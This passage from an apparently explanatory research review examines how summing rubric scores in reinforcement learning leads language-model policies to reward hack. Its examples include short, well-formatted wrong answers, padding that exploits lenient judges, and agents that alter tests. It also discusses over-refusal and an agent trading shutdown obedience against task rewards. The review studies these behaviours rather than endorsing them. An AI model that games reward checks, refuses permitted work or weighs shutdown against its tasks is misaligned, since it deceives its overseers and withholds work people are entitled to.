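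Strict all-or-nothing credit does not seem essential. When the judge could give each dimension a score from 0 to 3, appropriateness was 36.3. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered it only to 34.5. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, while the gap to the weighted sum is several times larger. All the successful versions have the judge assess related criteria together, but not all of them require every criterion to hold.

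### What is left after removing the sum

All policies trained by reinforcement learning remained less appropriate than the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to ProRubric still adding up its dimensions, which means a policy can still raise its score by writing more.

Two of their own controls cast doubt on this explanation. When they merged all the dimensions into one, leaving nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9. With the overall score, which has no explicit sum either, it was 36.7. So about 17 of the 28 points were still lost when the reward had no explicit sum. The single-dimension result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in about two thirds of the groups all the answers got the same reward and the policy could learn nothing from them. A judge that gives an overall score might also add up criteria internally. Even so, the two controls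 make it hard to blame the sum for most of the loss.

The results also differ between subjects. To compare four of them, the researchers scored 200 answers per subject on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and answering the main request first. Training on a weighted sum changed the scores as follows:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
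| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, giving one overall score worked nearly as well as ProRubric. In science, changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting the criteria one by one didn't help much, so the gain seems to need both grouping and rewriting. In writing, results improved under a plain sum, and the researchers do not know why. Their science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the differences could come from the rubrics as much as from the subjects.

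### Correctness, format and length

Reward hacking can also appear when a reward adds up three simple scores. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-4B on math problems. An answer could earn up to 1 point each for being correct, using the required format and staying within a length limit.

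Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score (the reward minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a maximum of 2, as the policy started to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

A short, tidy answer earns 2 points if it is wrong and 3 if it is correct, so the reward does not simply favor wrong answers. A policy that could always solve the problem would score lower if it gave up correctness.

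The failure therefore comes partly from learning dynamics. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so the policy learns them first, and correct answers then become too rare to learn from. Yuan and colleagues call this "shortcut lock-in". GRPO compares eight answers to the same problem, so if all eight are wrong, correctness has no effect on the update. If every answer had the same chance of being correct, an accuracy of 0.258 would leave about 9% of groups with no correct answer, and an accuracy of 0.090 would leave 47%.

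The sum makes the problem worse by ranking some correct answers below wrong ones. A correct answer that is badly formatted and over the length limit earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that meets both requirements earns 2, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. Such conflicts were probably common early in training. On three mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 55.9% accuracy but used the right format only 25.6% of the time, so at least 30% of its answers were correct but badly formatted. A reward that gave points for format and length only when the answer was correct would have ranked these answers above well-formatted wrong ones.

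Yuan and colleagues instead kept the sum and changed its weights during training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to a score if it is lower than the others, fluctuates more, or has stopped improving. With *Uᵢ* as the product of these three signals for score *i*, and *K* scores in total, the weight is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

Suppose accuracy scores average 0.1, and format and length scores each average 0.95. If the weights depended only on the signal for low scores, at the paper's default setting, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.6, and format and length about 0.2 each. A wrong answer with full marks for format and length would then earn about 0.4 points, while a correct answer that scored zero on both would earn about 2.6.

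The benchmark results help distinguish two faults in the fixed sum. The table gives each policy's scores and their total, which the fixed sum rewards. The third row shows an earlier method that gives more weight to scores that are improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 137.9 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 226.1 |
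| More weight on improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 242.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 200.3 |

The policy in the third row scores higher on both accuracy and the total than the policy trained with fixed weights. Fixed-weight training optimizes that total, so its failure to reach the best policy comes from the learning process rather than the objective.

AMRP's policy is the most accurate, but its total is lower than that of either other trained policy. Anyone who prefers it must think that equal weights undervalue accuracy. That is an objection to the weights, not to addition, because a fixed weighted sum would rank AMRP's policy above the one in the third row if accuracy counted for more than about 5.4 times as much as each other score. Yuan and colleagues tried giving accuracy a fixed weight only twice that of each other score, which raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%. At that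 ratio, a correct answer that fails on format and length only ties with a wrong answer that passes both.

The training method also matters. With the same three scores and fixed equal weights, GDPO, which standardises each score before adding it, reached 52.5% accuracy with almost the same total score as GRPO. PPO reached 54.3% accuracy, but its format score rose only to 53.5 and its length score did not improve. When Yuan and colleagues used GRPO with equal weights on a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%.

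### A search agent that looked busy

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a small model that answers questions by searching for information. The reward was the sum of an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and a score for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

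At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%, although the reward was about 0.50 and the agent seemed to base 88% of its answers on retrieved text. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Suspecting that answers were being cut off, Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again.

Verma then made the other scores depend on correctness:

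$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{other scores and penalties})$$

The factor in front of the brackets is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Good use of sources now adds nothing to the reward if the answer is wrong, so source use and correctness are complements. But the penalties also drop to zero for wrong answers, so extra searches don't lower the reward when the agent fails.

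According to Verma, the agent did better with this reward than with the plain sum, where it kept training but got worse. With F1 alone, the agent made far too many searches and collapsed by about step 600. Adding scores cannot have caused that collapse, because the reward had only one score.

Verma argues that changing the weights in a sum only moves the problem elsewhere. That is true in principle, but a large enough weight on correctness can make the problem small. If correctness is worth 10 points and everything else at most 1 in total, full marks on the rest can make up for a loss of at most 10 percentage points of accuracy.

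The figures are uncertain. Verma reports that two evaluations of the same version of the agent, each on 500 questions, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall attributed to reward hacking. The tests that removed one score at a time were also unfinished. One ran out of memory, one stopped early and one had not started. The account illustrates how adding up scores can fail, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

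### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric can also fail because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a strong judge, which made relatively few mistakes in applying the rubric, and then had three leading models compare the trained and untrained policies on medical questions.

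When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 less relevant and 0.85 less factually correct.

The rubrics did little to discourage this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and 8.6% was on criteria that required it to be true or to leave something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

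Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows that a policy can sacrifice what the reward leaves out even if people's values are additive. But Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment cannot rule out additivity as a cause, because it also used a weighted sum. They ran each configuration once and describe the link between the rubrics and the decline in quality as a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an extra test that comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, which checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The table shows the effect on appropriateness.

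| | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The extra criterion, which was simply added to the sum, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. ProRubric, which puts the original criteria into all-or-nothing groups, raised it by 10.8. Using both raised it by 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. If the two remedies fixed the same problem, using both should add little to using one, so missing criteria and aggregation look like largely separate causes of about the same size.

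There are two reasons for caution. The extra criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so it trains the policy on something close to the test. The judge also applied the criterion crudely, failing 54% of the untrained model's answers, 56% of harmless rewordings and 82% of answers padded with terms from the rubric. The criterion may therefore have worked mainly by discouraging padding.

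### Judges that give credit too easily

A policy can also learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training another policy with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. They measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three leading models rejected the credit. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

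The most common mistake, at 33% of these wrongly credited criteria, was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A judge that overlooks missing parts will also pass incomplete groups under conjunctive aggregation, which should give credit only when every criterion in a group is met. A designer could avoid this by having the judge check each criterion separately and combining the verdicts in code.

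Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same kind of failure over time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to new medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. If the training judge had simply been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

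As a remedy, they randomly leave out some criteria at each step, omitting the same ones for all answers to a prompt. With about half the criteria missing, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

The reward at every step was still a weighted sum, and the expected comparison between answers was the same as before. Let *δₖ* be how far an answer's verdict on criterion *k* is above the group average, and *f* the fraction of criteria left out. If each criterion drops out independently, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales it, has

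$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

When criteria are dropped at random, an answer's average lead is its original lead multiplied by a constant, and only the noise depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and they ran each condition once. But dropping criteria adds no interaction between them, so its success suggests that some reward hacking comes from training too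 long on the same fixed checks.

Researchers need to know what a judge's bias is to show that it can cause reward hacking, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created biases deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, CHERRL, takes an ordinary judge's score and adds 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such biases on two datasets, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

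Rewarding self-praise could lower quality substantially. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Only the bonus differed between the two training runs, so it must have caused the lower score.

Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers, even though the bonus was worth 0.5 in any answer. On the instruction-following dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and reward hacking began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and reward hacking didn't begin until about step 478.

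But CHERRL does not rule out the weighted sum as a cause of reward hacking. The bonus is added to the score, and a policy can earn it with a bad answer. Wang and colleagues did not test a bonus that only good answers could earn. The improvement to 47.4 with the ordinary judge is also a gain in rubric coverage, which rose in the medical experiment while appropriateness collapsed.

### How to tell the causes apart

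Each rival explanation predicts that some change would reduce reward hacking, or fail to, while the scores are still added up.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Add the criterion as one more term in the sum | Quality recovers |
| Lenient judge | Train with a more accurate judge, using the same rubric and sum | Quality recovers |
| Learning dynamics | Start from a policy that already does well on every score, and train on the same sum | Quality stays high |
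| Cheating on the task | Replace the sum with a single pass-or-fail score | Cheating continues |

Cheating on the task means, for example, changing the tests instead of fixing the program, which an agent can do under any aggregation rule.

A direct test of additivity would hold all of these things fixed. The judge would check each criterion separately, as it does for a weighted sum. A program would then compute one policy's reward by summing the verdicts and another's by scoring them in all-or-nothing groups. Any difference between the two policies could not come from the judge reading the criteria differently.

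A third policy should train on groups of the same sizes with the criteria assigned at random. If people value urgency and clear instructions more when an answer has both, grouping those two criteria should work better than grouping urgency with an unrelated one. If random groups worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as making it harder to earn points by padding an answer.

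## Does it explain poor trade-offs between helpfulness and safety?

A missing interaction between helpfulness and safety is one possible cause of poor trade-offs, but wrong weights, a penalty with the wrong shape or an overloaded network can also cause them. The published experiments do not distinguish between these causes.

The failures take two forms. A model may refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer, because the wording sounds violent (over-refusal). Or it may give dangerous help because the answer is so useful to the user. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. They argue that training on a single score often leads to one failure or the other, because in a weighted sum a high score on one attribute can hide a serious violation on another.

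### A fixed exchange rate

Researchers still train models on weighted sums of rewards. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), for example, gives helpfulness a weight *w* and harmlessness a weight 1 − *w*, then varies *w* to trace the trade-off between them. For any *w*, a point of harmlessness is worth the same amount of helpfulness whether the answer is almost harmless or very dangerous.

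Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model can refuse, name the products to keep apart, or explain in detail how to make a toxic gas. The last three columns of the table show three possible rewards.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − harm | Helpfulness − 3 × harm | Helpfulness − harm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety warning | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
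| Recipe for the gas | 9 | 4 | 5 | −3 | −7 |

The recipe scores highest if each point of harm cancels out 1 point of helpfulness, and the refusal scores highest if it cancels out 3. The warning, which most people would want, doesn't score highest at any weight on harm, because it beats the refusal only if the weight is below 2 and beats the recipe only if the weight is above about 2.33. If a designer gradually raises the weight, the model will switch from the recipe straight to the refusal. Weights that vary with the prompt, like ArmoRM's, would not help, because all three answers respond to the same prompt and so get the same weight.

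Squaring the harm solves the problem, because a small risk then lowers the reward only slightly and a large risk lowers it a lot. The reward is still additive, so the example is evidence only against a linear reward.

An interaction between helpfulness and harm matters if helpfulness is worth less in a harmful answer. With the squared penalty on harm, a policy that already gives the recipe can still gain reward by explaining the steps more clearly. Few people would count that as an improvement, and no penalty on harm alone can remove the gain. To remove it, the reward would have to stop counting helpfulness once harm passed some limit.

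### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one network

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied what happens when one reward model learns both helpfulness and harmlessness from people's choices. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate sets of comparisons for the two attributes. From each of six small language models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models.

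They then measured how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher. The table shows some of the average percentages. XSTest is a set of prompts containing both dangerous requests and harmless ones with alarming words.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Answers that only look helpful (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
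| Dangerous requests that a model should refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest: should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest: should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

The models trained on harmlessness alone were better at rejecting answers that only look helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as robustness to misleading answers. But these models picked the worse answer to ordinary instructions 84% of the time, so they may simply have favoured whichever answer looked less helpful.

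Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives of helpfulness and harmlessness interfere, because the mixed models often did worse than models trained on just one of them. The mixed models averaged about 61% on the safety tests, compared with about 71% for the models trained on harmlessness alone. On the helpfulness tests, they averaged only about 1 point below the models trained on helpfulness alone.

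The mixed models look better in the XSTest results. A reward model that always preferred a refusal would score 100% on the dangerous prompts and 0% on the harmless ones, for an average of 50%. The harmlessness models averaged 52%, and the helpfulness models, which nearly always preferred an answer, averaged 51%. The mixed models averaged 75%, so they were much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. They still preferred a refusal for 36% of the harmless prompts and an answer for 14% of the dangerous ones.

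The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention, which is the share of comparisons the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialised model got right. It was 62% on the safety tests and 57% on the helpfulness tests. But if one specialised model always chose the refusal and another always chose the answer, one of them would be right in every comparison between a refusal and an answer, though neither could tell when to refuse. A mixed model that didn't match their combined score would therefore not have lost much.

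### Evidence from inside the models

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons (individual units of a network) that handle each objective, selecting the 10% most active on each kind of data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on the safety tests by about 12 points. But accuracy on the harmless XSTest prompts rose by 27 points and fell by almost exactly as much on the dangerous ones. These neurons therefore seem to make the models favour refusals in general, rather than help them recognise danger.

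The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered safety test scores by 10.0 points and helpfulness test scores by 4.4. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons do the same job for both objectives by copying the neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The safety tests averaged −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which is fairly good evidence of a conflict over safety. The helpfulness tests averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is little evidence for or against a conflict.

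### Interference is not the same as interaction

Interference concerns how a network stores what it learns, while additive independence concerns what people prefer. Even if people's values were perfectly additive, a small network might use the same neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that learning one could damage the other. A large network could avoid this interference by representing the two attributes in separate neurons, yet still combine them non-additively, so that helpfulness adds no value to a harmful answer.

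In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed version of the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, predicted 64.4% of held-out choices correctly, about 6 percentage points less than either specialised version. For the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was about 1 point. People's values were the same in both cases, so the smaller model's larger gap probably reflects its limited capacity. However, the GPT-2 models did not show the same trend, and even the largest model in the study was very small by current standards.

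The labels could also conflict, because one part of the data favours the more helpful answer and the other favours the less harmful one. Similar pairs of answers can then have opposite labels, and no single score can agree with both, whether or not it is additive. Tanwar and Atanasova did not compare four versions of the same answer, so their results do not show whether helpfulness and harmlessness interact in the mixed models' scores.

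Over-refusal can arise even when the reward for harmless prompts contains no safety term. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model only for helpfulness on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, it rewarded the model for reasoning through harmful content and then giving a safe answer. The harmful reasoning spread to the harmless prompts and made the model's answers to them less helpful. The paper attributes this to a limit, shared by both kinds of prompt, on how far the policy could move from its starting model. Changing the weight on safety or adding an interaction term to the harmless-prompt reward would not address that cause.

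### Can helpfulness and safety share a scale?

When the reward itself is at fault, there are three rival explanations. The designer may have chosen the wrong weights, the formula may lack an interaction or threshold, or there may be no right formula because helpfulness and safety have no common scale.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure. It argues that if he was right, better data cannot reveal the correct weights for these values, because none exist. A programmer's saved afternoon and a stranger's lost privacy may be an example. A designer can assign points to both, but nothing makes a point of one equal to a point of the other.

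The philosopher Ruth Chang replies to this kind of argument in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. She calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. For example, justice and mercy may share no unit, but a just policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

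Chang stresses that things can be compared only in some respect, such as legitimacy in this case. For an AI system's answers, that respect might be the overall benefit to the people affected. By that standard, refusing to help someone make a nerve agent is clearly better than saving them an hour of research, even if no unit measures both safety and convenience. Comparisons are easiest when an important instance of one value is weighed against a trivial instance of the other.

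This reply justifies asking people which of two answers is better overall, but doesn't by itself justify averaging the resulting scores, as training does. Chang accepts that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, which requires numbers with meaningful differences. But a person who can compare every gamble over the answers may still have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which represents those choices without measuring amounts of helpfulness or safety.

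### When neither answer is better

Some pairs of answers may be incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains the usual test for this, which philosophers call the small improvement test. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might poison someone, and an annotator has no preference between a detailed answer and a vague one. The experimenter then improves the detailed answer slightly, for example by correcting a historical date. If the original answers were equally good, the improved one would now be better than the vague one, so if the annotator still has no preference, the original answers were not equally good.

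A reward model cannot represent this result, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to utility functions in general and cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

The test is not conclusive, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers think one option is better but we don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some comparisons have no definite answer. Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

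Ordinary preference data hide the problem because annotators usually have to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person who resolves each hard choice by weighing two utilities, with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. If the weight on the first utility has mean *t* and standard deviation *τ*, the person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

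$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right)$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the leads of *x* over *y* on the two utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose *t* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.1. If *x* is 4 points more helpful but 4 points less safe, its average lead is 0.8 and the person chooses it about 84% of the time. If *x* is 0.8 points better on both, its average lead is also 0.8, but the person always chooses it. A Bradley-Terry model would predict 69% in both cases because the lead is the same. It treats choices against *x* as random mistakes, although they happen only when the person has to trade one value for the other.

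### Putting safety first

Alternatively, safety may always take priority, as in the lexicographic preferences that Fishburn describes. A person then compares two answers on safety and considers helpfulness only if they are equally safe. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small gains can outweigh a large loss.

Benavoli and colleagues apply this idea to an AI agent that should shut down when told to. They assume that the value of obeying and the value of the agent's task do not depend on each other, so utility is the sum of the two. The agent obeys if the bonus for obeying is larger than anything it could gain by continuing to work. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 points and the bonus is 25. The agent shuts down if it would miss two tasks worth a total of 20 points, but not if it would miss three worth a total of 30.

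A designer could raise the bonus for obedience, but the total score from a long enough list of tasks would always exceed it. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3. All obedient actions would have the same score, and the agent would have no reason to do its tasks well. Benavoli and colleagues instead keep the obedience and task scores separate and compare obedience first. The agent then always obeys, and still prefers the obedient action with the higher task score.

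Lexicographic preferences can satisfy additive independence, so a fixed exchange rate can fail completely without any interaction between the attributes.

A very large finite penalty for harm comes close to giving safety strict priority over helpfulness, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and a harmful answer loses 11 points, so every safe answer scores higher than every harmful one. If a policy's rate of harmful answers rises by 1 percentage point, the added penalty averages only 0.11 points per answer. Training would therefore favor the change if it made answers 0.2 points more helpful on average.

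Strict priority has the opposite problem. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill and is asked to drive to fetch coffee. Every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the rule, read literally, forbids the trip. Almost any useful answer also has a tiny chance of contributing to harm, so a model that put safety strictly first would refuse nearly everything. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

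Designers who put safety first therefore tend to use a threshold. *SPA* (2025) requires harmlessness to reach a set level before training improves helpfulness, and reports that this made two open models more helpful while keeping them safe. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a labelling rule that prefers the more helpful answer if both are harmless, and the less harmful answer otherwise. Under this rule, helpfulness doesn't affect the choice between two harmful answers, so the threshold creates an interaction. Reward transformations that give low scores more weight also penalise serious harm more heavily, but many of them remain additive.

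### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would help, or that people would answer a particular question differently.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong weights | One fixed weight reduces both over-refusal and harmful answers to an acceptable level |
| Wrong shape of penalty | No weight works, but rescaling the harm score does |
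| Missing interaction | Rescaling each score separately fails, and people place less value on extra helpfulness in a harmful answer |
| Strict priority for safety | People reject any added risk of harm, however small, for any gain in helpfulness |
| No common scale | People have no preference between two answers, even after a small improvement to one |
| Interference | A larger network, or a separate one for each attribute, works better with the same data |

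A researcher testing the weights would have to report over-refusal and harmful answers separately, since an average can stay the same while one failure replaces the other. A test for a common scale would have to let annotators say that they cannot compare two answers. The same annotators should also judge some pairs twice, because if people have different fixed weights, they will disagree with each other about trade-offs but each person will be consistent.

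Tanwar and Atanasova's models would allow a direct test of interference. A researcher could take a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness models' scores, choosing the best weight on one set of prompts, and compare it with the mixed model on new prompts. The sum is additive, but its two scores come from separate networks, so they cannot interfere with each other. If the sum were better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, the mixed model's errors would probably come from interference. If the mixed model were better, the researcher could rescale each score nonlinearly before adding them, to see whether that closed the gap.

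## What do non-additive rewards fix, and what do they cost?

Non-additive rewards can withhold credit for a quality that is worthless by itself, such as a clear explanation of the wrong dose. But they usually give the policy less to learn from, and some of the judge's mistakes do more harm. Researchers have also proposed keeping the sum and changing only the scores that go into it. This can stop a very high score on one attribute from offsetting a very low score on another, but the credit for each attribute still doesn't depend on the others.

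### Transforming scores before adding them

The log-sigmoid method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 starts from a goal, which is to produce answers that are good on every property. Take one property first. The starting model gives answer *a* with probability *π*₀(*a*), and a judge would call that answer good with probability *P*(good | *a*). By Bayes' rule, keeping only the good answers would give a policy proportional to *π*₀(*a*) *P*(good | *a*). Wang and colleagues add an exponent to control how hard training pushes towards good answers:

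$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,P(\text{good} \mid a)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty is proportional to *π*₀(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*β*). When *β* = 1, this policy matches the reference policy *π*₀ conditioned on a good output if the reward *u* is the logarithm of *P*(good | *a*).

Here "good" means that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference answer, which has probability sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(reference)). With several properties and independent judgements, these probabilities multiply, so the reward is the sum of their logarithms:

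$$u(a) = \sum_i \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r_i(a) - r_i(\text{reference})\big)$$

This sum is the logarithm of a product, but the reward still contains no interaction. Suppose the chance of being good on each of two properties is either 0.9 or 0.1. The chance of being good on both is then 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.01, which gives an interaction *D* of 0.64. The logarithms of these chances give a *D* of zero. The product reappears only in the policy's probabilities, because penalised training exponentiates the reward.

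Exponentiating a sum of raw scores also gives a product, so the difference lies in the shape of each factor. A raw score's factor can grow without limit, whereas the sigmoid cannot exceed 1. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With *β* at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed scores. This curvature prevents one excellent score from making up for a poor one.

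The independence assumption matters most for mediocre answers. If an answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90%. Multiplying the two chances gives 81%, which is at most 9 percentage points off. If each chance is 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the product, 25%, could be off by as much as 25 points.

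Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. Policies trained on the transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain close to the starting model, where a policy has little room for reward hacking, to a better balance between the two attributes. Further away, the policies trained on raw scores got worse as they exploited the reward.

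The reference answer was essential. Subtracting its score without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference, because that shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount. Taking the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than raw scores, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the curve bends at an arbitrary score.

The transformation in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* has a similar aim but borrows its shape from economics. Under the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about utility functions, an extra piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and almost nothing to someone with plenty. The method sets a threshold *τ* for each score *r* and uses

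$$T(r) = \begin{cases} U(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ b\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases} \qquad U(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1 - \gamma}$$

where *U* becomes the logarithm when *γ* is 1. A larger *b* penalises low scores more, and a larger *γ* makes gains above the threshold count for less.

The experiments transformed only the harmlessness score, with *τ* = 0, *b* = 2 and *γ* = 1. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same plain sum, 2, as one that scores 1 on both. After the transformation, the first totals 4 − 4 = 0 and the second totals 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. An extra point of helpfulness still adds one point to either total, so the method makes the reward nonlinear in harmlessness but adds no interaction between the two scores.

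A judge model compared a Gemma 2B policy trained on this reward with one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the first policy won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties.

Two further runs make this result harder to interpret:

| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
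|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for low scores and flattening of high ones | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Flattening only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

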